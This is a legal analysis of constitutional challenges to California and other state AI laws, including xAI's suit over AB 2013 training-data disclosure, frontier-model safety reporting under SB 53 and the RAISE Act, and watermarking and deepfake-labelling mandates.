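AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, free or paid, including companies that substantially modify someone else's model. It applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal entity.

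The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics. It must identify the sources or owners of the datasets and disclose whether it bought or licensed the data, when it collected them, and when it first used them. It must also give the number and types of data points and disclose whether the datasets include material protected by intellectual property law, personal information or aggregate consumer information. Finally, it must explain how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data.

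The twelve topics are a minimum, and the law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be. It has no penalties of its own, so California would probably enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. When the law took effect, Attorney General Rob Bonta had issued no guidance.

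xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and has since become SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a disclosure that names only broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing. OpenAI's is also general. It sorts the data for all its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

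California first argued that xAI had no standing to sue, which requires a real threat of enforcement. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Judge Jesus Bernal found the threat credible because xAI had complied only in part, plainly wanted to disclose no more, and had no assurance that the state would not enforce the law. California could have weakened the whole case by declaring xAI's short disclosure sufficient. By not doing so, the state kept its power to demand more but strengthened xAI's claim that nobody knows what the law requires.

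### Commercial speech and the Zauderer dispute

xAI asked for strict scrutiny on the ground that the law favors some content and viewpoints over others. It pointed to the exemptions for security and defense systems. Sokhansanj thought this argument weak, since exempting a system because of its purpose does not favor anyone's opinion. xAI also argued that California wanted to expose biased training data and so indirectly influence what Grok says.

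Bernal rejected both the suspicion and the test on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his ruling at length. The passage about bias that xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law's text. A developer can disclose its sources and go on using them. Bernal saw nothing political in, for example, a customer wanting to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on its answers. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models they thought politically slanted, but considered them entitled to.

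He therefore classified the summaries as commercial speech. A training-data summary does not propose a sale, which is the core meaning of commercial speech, but the Ninth Circuit also counts disclosures that inform the parties to an actual or potential transaction about it. This broader definition favors the state, because buyers might want to know almost anything about a product. Without it, though, many ordinary disclosure rules in finance and public health would face strict scrutiny.

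Bernal then chose between two tests for commercial speech, the lenient *Zauderer* review and the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer*, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* except for misleading advertisements. He cited *Milavetz* (2010), in which the Court applied *Zauderer* to advertisements by bankruptcy lawyers and explained that it had used *Central Hudson* for advertising that was not misleading.

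Appeals courts disagree about this limit. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of a rule that made companies say whether their products contained minerals that financed war in central Africa, and it confined Zauderer to advertising and labels at the point of sale. In 2019 a majority of an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Bernal, held that Zauderer also covers health and safety warnings unrelated to deception. But it found San Francisco's required warning on soda advertisements unduly burdensome. Bernal was more cautious than Ninth Circuit precedent required, although he could have distinguished the 2019 case because training data usually has little to do with health.

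The choice of test probably did not affect the March ruling, because Bernal refused the injunction even under the stricter one. xAI had argued that the summaries had no clear value to consumers. He replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them. But he also wrote that later evidence might show that the summaries do little to help people choose, or that California had demanded more than it needed. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood required for a preliminary injunction.

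That conclusion is open to attack, because *Central Hudson* puts the burden of justifying the law on the government. The Ninth Circuit has held that this is also true at the preliminary stage, once a challenger makes a colorable claim that the law infringes its speech. Bernal held the thin evidence against xAI, even though California was responsible for supplying much of what was missing. The Ninth Circuit also sometimes grants an injunction to a challenger who raises only "serious questions," if the challenger would suffer much more without the injunction than the government would with it. A "distinct possibility" of success might meet that standard, and a company cannot make its secrets confidential again after publishing them.

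### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep confidential. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI said that information about its datasets fits this definition. It argued that developers look for good data their rivals aren't using, so a published list of sources would give those rivals a "roadmap," while consumers care how a model performs.

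The leading case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research data before it could sell a pesticide, and federal law later allowed the agency to disclose some of these data and use them in considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets protected by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment, because the power to exclude others is essential to a trade secret and disclosure destroys that power.

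Whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data it submitted earlier. After Congress changed the law in 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data and chose to submit them anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

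Under this reasoning, xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is strongest for its oldest models. The company released its first Grok model in 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before Newsom signed the law. When it trained them, California's trade secret law protected its information and no statute required it to publish a summary. It trained its later models knowing that the duty was coming. The trade secrets behind the older models are probably its least valuable, except where xAI reused the older datasets.

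xAI has an answer for the newer models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a permit to sell a dangerous pesticide is a special government benefit, while selling raisins is not. The government could not treat access to the raisin market as payment for taking part of a farmer's crop. Selling a chatbot looks more like selling raisins, since nobody needs California's permission to do it. If a court agreed, a developer would not give up its secrets merely by continuing to do business in the state after the law passed.

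The company also argued that AB 2013 causes an automatic or "per se" taking, which would make the inquiry into expectations unnecessary. It relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court required California to pay if it gave union organizers a right to enter farms. But *Monsanto* also concerned disclosure, and the Court still made the result depend on expectations. A closer precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, blocked a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. However, that law required companies to list every added ingredient in order of weight, which is far more precise than the high-level summary AB 2013 requires.

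Bernal did not have to settle these questions, because a trade secret is a particular piece of information and xAI had not shown which secrets it would have to publish. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI could have tried to describe its secrets confidentially, since courts often let companies file evidence under seal. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published also made its claim harder to believe. Sokhansanj pointed out that if California accepts those summaries, xAI would have to show that an equally general account of its own data would reveal something valuable.

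On appeal, xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. That claim is plausible for an unusual source, such as an archive that only one company has thought to license, but much less plausible for a category like "public internet data," which xAI has already named.

Even a strong takings claim might not stop the law, since the usual remedy is money. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block disclosure because the company could sue for compensation afterward. xAI argues that AB 2013 doesn't provide for compensation. The state would answer that developers can seek it in court, so a judge has no reason to suspend the law for everyone.

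### Vagueness

Under due process, a law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it requires and set standards that keep officials from enforcing it arbitrarily. Courts insist on more clarity when a law affects speech. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against broadcasters because the FCC had not warned them that a single swear word or a moment of nudity could break its rules.

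xAI said that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point," explain what makes a summary high-level, or limit what else a developer might have to disclose. Bernal thought the twelve topics made up for the loose phrase that introduces them. He noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not claimed that people in the industry find it ambiguous. As for the open-ended list, the Ninth Circuit has upheld laws that contain no list of factors at all, so an incomplete list was probably clear enough.

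Bernal took two other complaints more seriously. AB 2013 refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, which could include much more. He left the meaning of these terms to be settled with evidence about what legislators meant and how the industry uses them. xAI also asked whether a company must describe the data behind a model it licenses from someone else. The law leaves this unclear, but xAI had not said that it used such a model. Its motion had argued that the law was vague both on its face and as applied to xAI, but Bernal treated the suit as an as-applied challenge, in which a company can complain only about problems it actually has.

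The ruling is reasonable given the statute's wording but gives little weight to the consequences of a mistake. A developer that discloses too much because it fears a state lawsuit loses its trade secret permanently, while a company that misjudges an ordinary reporting rule can file a correction. Bonta could remove most of the problem by publishing a page of guidance or a sample summary, which makes it harder to argue that a court should strike down the statute.

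### Facts about a product and opinions about a controversy

The Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions and to give them a telephone number. The justices held, five to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centers post a notice saying they had no medical license, partly because the notice had to appear in as many as 13 languages. But the majority said it was not questioning established health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

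The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to technology companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a suit by Musk's social media company. AB 587 made large platforms report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced their rules. California said it only wanted companies to describe their existing policies. The court held that the reports probably compelled noncommercial speech, because companies would have to reveal their opinions on contentious issues using the state's categories. The provisions failed strict scrutiny, and California later agreed not to enforce them.

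A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had ruled against a requirement that companies write confidential reports on risks to children. That rule was part of California's children's design code of 2022, which also made companies plan how to reduce children's exposure to harmful content. The court saw the required plans as enlisting companies to censor speech for the state.

Most of AB 2013 requires factual disclosures that commit a developer to no opinion, such as whether it bought a dataset. The copyright disclosure comes closer to a live controversy, since authors and artists are suing AI developers over their training data, but a developer has to say only whether the data include protected works, not whether it used them lawfully. The requirement most vulnerable to challenge is probably the one on data cleaning, because a developer must state the purpose of the cleaning.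 A company that had removed racist or politically extreme material would have to explain why, which could amount to the kind of opinion that *X Corp.* protects. A court could avoid that problem by reading the requirement narrowly, so that "to remove offensive text" would be enough.

On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel applied the same distinction to two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explain how the court treated each requirement.

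| What companies must disclose | Type of speech | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own sources (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2) | Commercial | Passes intermediate scrutiny |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and others they don't control (Scope 3) | Noncommercial | Fails strict scrutiny |
| Their financial risks from climate change (SB 261) | Noncommercial | Unconstitutional |

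Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, compared reports of a company's own emissions to product warnings for investors, because the company states a figure without having to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority found that Scope 3 figures concern other people's conduct and were "insufficiently tethered" to the company's own operations, and that SB 261 required "subjective ideological assessments." Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The court decided only which claims will probably succeed, and a trial judge must still decide whether the emissions law can survive without its Scope 3 requirement.

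Training data resembles the first row of the table much more than the second. The developer chose the data and built its product from it. Even data bought from another company is comparable to purchased electricity, which falls under Scope 2. The data may describe or belong to other people, but the decision to use it is the developer's own conduct.

California has weaker evidence for AB 2013, however. In the climate case, the court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent when companies had to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. California would need similar evidence that people read training-data summaries and choose differently because of them. It also has to argue that the summaries are too general to reveal secrets but specific enough to be useful. Some facts could meet both conditions. For instance, a patient might want to know that a model was trained on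 medical journals, which would not surprise a rival. But the more general the summaries are, the harder it is to show that they help anyone.

### The appeal

In its opening brief in May 2026, xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that information that helps people choose among AI models is "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Free-speech advocates do not all side with developers. The Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, filed a brief a week after California's reply, arguing that transparency laws can break the largest companies' monopoly on information about their own systems, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

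The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, nine days after the climate ruling. Popular AI, citing Reuters, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The climate decision suggests one possible limit, that the information must be factual, concern the company's own operations and matter to a transaction. AB 2013 mostly meets those conditions. A harder question for California is how much detail it may demand on each topic, since a list of every website a developer copied would also be factual and about its own product.

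The court had not ruled by November 28. Bernal has paused the trial case until it does, and developers must still publish their summaries. If the judges affirm, they could follow the panel in the climate case and apply intermediate scrutiny without deciding when Zauderer applies. That would keep AB 2013 in force but leave later disclosure laws open to the same dispute.

The reach of a ruling for xAI would depend on its grounds. If the court held only that California had asked for too much detail, legislators could shorten the list of required disclosures. But if it held that a factual account of how a company makes its product is not commercial speech, most AI transparency laws would face strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the case could undermine existing and future laws. The climate ruling makes the broader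 outcome less likely, because a three-judge panel must ordinarily follow an earlier panel's ruling.

### Safety disclosures under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The most important of these laws apply to frontier models. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When large developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul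 signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Some of these duties look safe under the Ninth Circuit's cases. A developer is describing facts about its own business when it reports a theft of its model weights or states a model's release date, its intended uses or whether an outside laboratory tested it. These disclosures resemble reports of Scope 1 emissions. Test scores probably do too, even when experts disagree about what a score means, as long as the developer reports the result and not a conclusion the state has chosen.

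The catastrophic-risk assessments are more vulnerable. A developer must estimate the chance of disasters that have not happened, and experts disagree about that chance. A challenger would compare this to SB 261, which required companies to assess uncertain future risks, and to the children's design code, which required them to judge the dangers of their own products. Sending some assessments only to state officials, as SB 53 requires for models that a company uses internally, would not remove the problem, because the design-code reports were also confidential.

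California would have several good replies. SB 53 concerns harm that a company's own product might cause, whereas SB 261 concerned harm that a changing climate might cause to the company. The state defines catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, which are much less ideological than "hate speech" or "disinformation." Developers also set their own risk thresholds and choose their own methods, so a company that considers the danger remote can explain why. These differences could persuade a court to treat the assessments as commercial speech, but the assessments would still be predictions rather than facts. A developer that rejects the idea of AI catastrophe would still have to publish a document about managing it.

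Leading developers had published similar frameworks before any law required it, which makes the burden look small. xAI's own framework is dated December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013, and its suit does not challenge SB 53. Voluntary publication does not waive a company's right to object to a mandate, but it helps the state argue that companies can comply without distorting their message.

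A takings claim would be weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and requires the government to leave them out of its public reports. A company could also use redaction to hide embarrassing information, but the option removes the basis for xAI's complaint that a developer must choose between breaking the law and giving away its property. California could add a similar clause to AB 2013 without dropping any of the twelve disclosure topics.

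The climate ruling also shows how a challenge to part of a frontier law could endanger the rest. If a court found the risk assessments unconstitutional, it would have to ask whether legislators would have wanted the incident reports without them. Incident reporting can work by itself, since an official who learns of a stolen model can act without having read the company's risk assessment. The duty to follow a published framework could not survive without the framework, because the company would have nothing to follow.

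## Watermark and labelling laws

AB 2013 requires a developer to publish a single page about its model. A marking law requires more, because the developer must attach information to everything the model produces, including pictures that users will publish as their own. Both the developer and the user might object, although users have brought most of the lawsuits so far.

### California's AI Transparency Act

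California has revised its 2024 AI transparency law, SB 942, twice. The original version, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), applied to developers whose public systems had more than a million monthly users. It required them to provide a free tool that could recognize their own system's output, in addition to the hidden mark and the optional visible label. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the law's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

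Eight weeks after that start date, SB 1000 changed the requirements again, with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the user threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. It also removed the requirement for a visible label.

The text published by CalMatters (2026) still requires a hidden mark that gives the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with," but only as far as technically feasible. Written text and small edits such as cropping need no mark. The detection tool, now called a disclosure verification tool, must still be free, though a developer can send users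 to another company's tool.

Government lawyers can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that left its image generator unmarked for a year could owe about $1.8 million. A large company could easily pay that, but it could ruin a hobbyist. The Act did not cover hobbyists before September.

AB 853 also gave duties to companies that don't develop AI:

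- From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must look for marks that follow the main industry standards, show users what they say, and not knowingly strip them.
- From the same date, websites that host downloadable models must not knowingly offer one that fails to mark its output.
- From January 1, 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in a similar mark for genuine recordings.

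The hosting rule controls release, as the old encryption export rules did, so a researcher who wanted to post a small, unmarked image model with a paper could cite the export cases. Marking is also hard to enforce on models posted this way, because users who have the code can sometimes delete the step that adds the mark.

### What a hidden mark communicates

Developers can trace content with metadata, an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. Metadata is a short record stored in the same file as the content, often with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. An invisible watermark changes the pixels or sound very slightly, in a pattern that software can detect but people don't notice. To use fingerprints, the developer keeps a numerical summary of each output and checks suspect content against these records, without adding anything to the file. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency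 Act becomes operative* describes how the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry standards group, combines these methods so that people can use a watermark or fingerprint to find metadata that someone has removed from the file.

A state defending the watermark could compare it to the identification number that the law requires carmakers to stamp on each car. Nobody thinks of that number as the carmaker's speech. The watermark is also a little like Apple's signature on GovtOS, which only a phone would have read.

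But California's mark contains a statement people can understand, that a certain company's system made or altered the file at a certain time, and the Act requires a free public tool for reading it. The state can't easily argue both that the mark informs the public and that it communicates nothing. A small audience wouldn't help the state much either, since the Ninth Circuit treated even confidential reports as compelled speech in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. A court in California would probably find that the mark is speech, and the main dispute would be about which test applies.

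### Parody and the size of a label

The main ruling on AI labels concerns parody. In July 2024 Elon Musk reposted a video, made as parody by Christopher Kohls, in which a clone of then Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire." Governor Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued that month, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Musk's company X later filed their own suits.

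One of the laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue the person who distributed it. It exempted satire and parody only if they carried a label. According to the opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the label had to be at least as large as the biggest text in the video.

Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024. He reasoned that the required label would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video and many others, obscuring the parody. He also found that the requirement made satirists say something they would not otherwise have said, outside any commercial setting. He thought it would fail even a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because it was unduly burdensome. He left in force only a rule about spoken disclosures on audio recordings.

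California had argued that the law covered only harmful lies, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Mendez answered that the Supreme Court has protected even "deliberate lies about the government." The passage is quoted in the *NorCal Record* of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls.

His final ruling came on August 29, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he accepted election integrity as a compelling interest but found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect it. He also held that the law both censored and compelled speech. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him conceding that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity." HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta* describes the injunction as protecting the plaintiffs, so a satirist who wasn't part of the case might have to sue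 separately.

The companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Judge Mendez struck it down without ruling on the free speech claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 federal statute that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. On the court's reading, Section 230 barred the state from imposing this requirement.

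*Kohls* is weaker authority against labels in general than its outcome suggests. AB 2839 was mainly a ban on deceptive content, and the label was a condition of an exemption from it. Mendez did not have to decide whether a state could require only a small, neutral label. Allowing smaller type would resolve his objection to the label's size but not his objection about parody, because a joke that depends on briefly fooling the audience fails if they learn the truth first.

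Challengers have also won in other states. The website The Babylon Bee won a speech dispute with Hawaii (Unruh, 2026, *The Babylon Bee, fresh off speech war victory over Hawaii*). In September 2026, in a dispute about a campaign mailer, a federal judge in Helena barred Montana from enforcing its law on AI-generated images against a former state lawmaker and his political action committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*). That ruling protects only the plaintiffs.

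### The Babylon Bee's suit against New Mexico

On August 11, 2026, The Babylon Bee sued the members of New Mexico's ethics commission over HB 182, a 2024 law. The Piñon Post's *Babylon Bee says NM law ‘spoils the joke’* (2026) reports that HB 182 requires political advertisements to carry a prominent disclaimer if AI generated or manipulated their images, video or audio. The Bee had posted a mock travel advertisement in which an AI version of a state supreme court justice, who was up for election in November, announced rulings against the First Amendment "or any other amendment that lets people do things." It wants to publish more such satire without the label, and argues in its complaint that the law "spoils the joke as it begins."

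The election passed with no reported ruling, and the case was apparently still pending in early December.

New Mexico has an argument that California lacked, because it put the rule into its campaign finance law and the Supreme Court has been fairly receptive to disclaimers on political advertising. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight justices upheld a rule requiring political advertisements to identify who was responsible for them. The group behind the advertisements objected that the statement took up four seconds of advertisements as short as ten. The Court replied that disclaimers may burden speakers but do not stop anyone from speaking. It applied "exacting scrutiny," which requires a substantial relation to an important interest and is easier to pass than strict scrutiny.

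The Bee can answer that a sponsor's name doesn't contradict the advertisement, whereas a notice that the video is fake spoils the joke. I expect this argument to work for obvious satire and less well for realistic attack advertisements, which have no joke to protect. The Bee's suit probably won't settle how the law applies to those advertisements.

### The dispute over what labels do

FIRE also objects to mandatory labels outside elections. It argues in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that the government may not compel speech whether it is "an opinion, or fact, or even just metadata." The group testified against a Washington State bill that, like California's Act, would have required a hidden mark and a detection tool. It objected that the bill addressed no particular problem and burdened nearly all AI-made media to reach the small part that deceives anyone.

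It also argues that compulsory labels could backfire. They would make honest people's work look deceptive, while dishonest people would use tools from other states or countries. Viewers would expect a fake to carry a label, so these unlabelled fakes would seem more believable.

FIRE accepts that the government may require some factual disclosures to customers, citing country-of-origin labels on meat. But it describes this exception too narrowly. The D.C. Circuit upheld those labels in 2014, holding that *Zauderer* covers government interests other than preventing deception, though courts still disagree on this.

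Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's Act, treats the mark as one of those factual disclosures. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* quotes him comparing it to a "nutrition list." In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026), he says the goal is to help people decide what to trust, not to "tell people what to believe." A record of which system made a picture and when seems about as factual as a disclosure can be, and much less contentious than the abortion notice in *NIFLA*.

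On visible labels, however, Becker has moved close to FIRE's view. His statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) warns that visible labels suggest unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. California then deleted the visible label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supports the Act, objected that such labels are still the easiest way for people to see where content came from. Both sides are predicting how viewers will react, and neither offers evidence. But any state that defends a compulsory visible label will now have to explain why California's sponsor gave up an optional one.

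### Visible labels on a user's work

A requirement to put a visible label on something a user has made is the hardest mandate to defend. A satirist's video or an artist's picture usually doesn't propose a sale, so the lenient tests for commercial speech don't apply. Under *Riley*, a law that compels speech normally faces strict scrutiny, even if the speech is a statement of fact. The state may have a compelling interest in honest elections or in preventing fraud, but a rule covering every AI-made picture would include many that could not fool anyone, and people who ignore fraud laws will also ignore a labelling law.

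A narrower labelling rule would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. It could cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempt evident satire, and let speakers choose the wording and size of the label. A legislature could also require labels on works offered for sale. An online shop that sells AI-made portraits as the work of a human painter misleads its customers, and a rule requiring it to disclose that AI made them would fall well within *Zauderer*.

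### Visible labels on a developer's product

A developer has a weaker claim when the label concerns its own product and appears where customers use it. A notice in an app that says its pictures are AI-generated is factual, short and relevant to what the customer is paying for. The original version of California's Act required even less, because the developer only had to offer a label and the user decided whether to apply it. The Supreme Court preferred this kind of user control in *Playboy*.

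The notice could still be too large. In the soda case, the Ninth Circuit objected to a warning that would have filled 20 percent of each advertisement, when the evidence suggested that half that size would be enough. A logo across the middle of every generated picture would raise the same problem. It would also stay on the picture outside the app, and so label the user's work as well as the developer's product.

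Social media warnings that state more than a fact about the product have drawn lawsuits. California's AB 56, signed in October 2025, makes platforms warn minors who spend hours online about harm to their mental health, according to MLex's *Platforms shouldn't be ‘roving online censors' for states, NetChoice says* (2025). NetChoice sued in October 2026, Bilyk reports in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (2026). It had already sued Minnesota, whose law requires a warning every time anyone opens a social media site. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NetChoice calls this a "state-authored warning" about constitutionally protected speech. The California case was apparently still at an early stage in December.

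Colorado's appeal of the decision in *NetChoice v. Weiser*, which blocked a similar law, is now before the Tenth Circuit. Eighteen attorneys general have filed a brief supporting Colorado and defending what the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) calls "fact-based notices." The states' case is difficult because researchers disagree about how much harm social media causes and to whom. The Fifth Circuit blocked Texas's health warnings on pornography sites in 2024 for much the same reason.

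Even an ordinary product warning can violate the First Amendment. In August 2025 a federal judge permanently barred lawsuits to enforce a cancer warning requirement for titanium dioxide in cosmetics, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025). The Ninth Circuit had earlier rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger.

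An origin label avoids this objection, since a developer knows whether its own system made a picture. A legislature could lose that advantage by requiring the label to state a conclusion as well. A label saying that an image "may mislead you" or that AI content "can harm democracy" would be much closer to AB 56 than to a nutrition label.

### Hidden marks

A hidden watermark doesn't change how a picture looks, so it doesn't spoil a joke or take up space. Most of the reasoning in *Kohls* therefore doesn't apply to it. The mark also describes the developer's own system, much as a Scope 1 report describes a company's own emissions.

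It is hard to decide whether the mark is commercial speech. Even the Ninth Circuit's broad definition requires a transaction, and the developer's customer is the user, who already knows that AI made the picture. The mark is for strangers who see the picture later and may never buy anything from the developer. A challenger could argue that no transaction is involved and that strict scrutiny applies. California could reply that users also want to know what their files contain, or that the law regulates how a product works and burdens speech only incidentally. The second reply seems better because it doesn't require the mark to serve a customer. It would lead to the *O'Brien* form of intermediate scrutiny.

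If a court applied *Central Hudson*, California would have to show that the mark directly advances the state's aim, and some of the best evidence against that comes from its own legislators. The committee analysis calls watermarking a technology "in its infancy" and says people can strip marks fairly easily with screenshots, file compression or image editors such as Photoshop. Becker's statement adds that some methods can't withstand added noise or a change of file type. A screenshot copies the picture without its metadata, while engineers design invisible watermarks to survive ordinary copying. But someone determined to remove an invisible watermark can often do so by adding noise to the picture and having another AI model rebuild it.

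People can also forge watermarks. The committee describes feeding a real photograph into an image generator and getting it back unchanged except for the watermark. A politician could do this to pass off an embarrassing photograph as a fake. People who rely on the verification tool could then be worse off than if the photograph had no watermark. Requiring a record of whether a system created or altered the content would not expose the forgery, because the generator did technically process the file.

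The requirement that a mark be nearly impossible to remove therefore exceeds what current methods can reliably do. The words "to the extent it is technically feasible" spare developers an impossible duty but make it unclear how good a mark must be. A small developer that used a free metadata library could find out only in court whether it should have done more. A vagueness challenge would probably still fail, because due process doesn't require engineering precision and the reference to industry standards helps clarify the duty.

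Marks are easily lost, but this weakens the state's case less than FIRE suggests. A law can directly advance an aim without fully achieving it, and most people who share AI pictures have no reason to remove a mark. Many marks are lost by accident when platforms strip metadata from uploads. From January, AB 853 will forbid large platforms from knowingly doing this. The state's case would be easier still under *Zauderer*, where the Supreme Court said that governments may deal with a problem piece by piece.

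California would do well to define its aim modestly. The findings in SB 1000 mention election misinformation, fraud and extortion, and the committee describes a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Such criminals have good reason to strip a mark or use a tool that doesn't add one, and nobody on a live call would have uploaded a file to a verification tool. A mark is much more useful to a journalist checking an ordinary viral picture. If the state claimed only that benefit, it would be asserting a smaller interest but would have better evidence for it.

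Some users would have stronger objections than any developer. Disability Rights California told the committee that people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voices, and that a mark would misdescribe their words as synthetic and might reveal their disability. The legislature exempted assistive systems until 2029. After that, the mark must state whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology. This corrects the misdescription but makes the privacy problem worse, because recordings of people's own words would carry a lasting hint about their health. A user could challenge the requirement as applied to them, and would have a much better claim than a company that has to record its own name.

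Watermark mandates could also discourage anonymous speech, which the Supreme Court protected in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) when it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. California's verification tool generally may not reveal personal information, but each mark includes a unique identifier and a time, which a developer that keeps records might be able to match to an account. An anonymous cartoonist could reasonably worry about who might obtain those records. The legislature could ease this worry by forbidding developers to keep records that link marks to accounts.

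No developer appears to have challenged the Act. The committee recorded no opposition to SB 1000, and the trade group TechNet offered its support if the legislature made further changes, praising the bill for favoring hidden marks over what it called "unfeasible" visible ones. Platforms have more to object to, because from January 1 they must display information about pictures that their users posted and other companies' systems made. That duty looks more like reporting Scope 3 emissions, which the Ninth Circuit said companies need not do. It also makes a hidden mark visible to viewers, with the effect on trust that worried Becker. A platform could also raise Section 230, as X did successfully against AB 2655. California would answer that the new rule only makes platforms pass on data already in the file, whereas AB 2655 made them judge what was deceptive.

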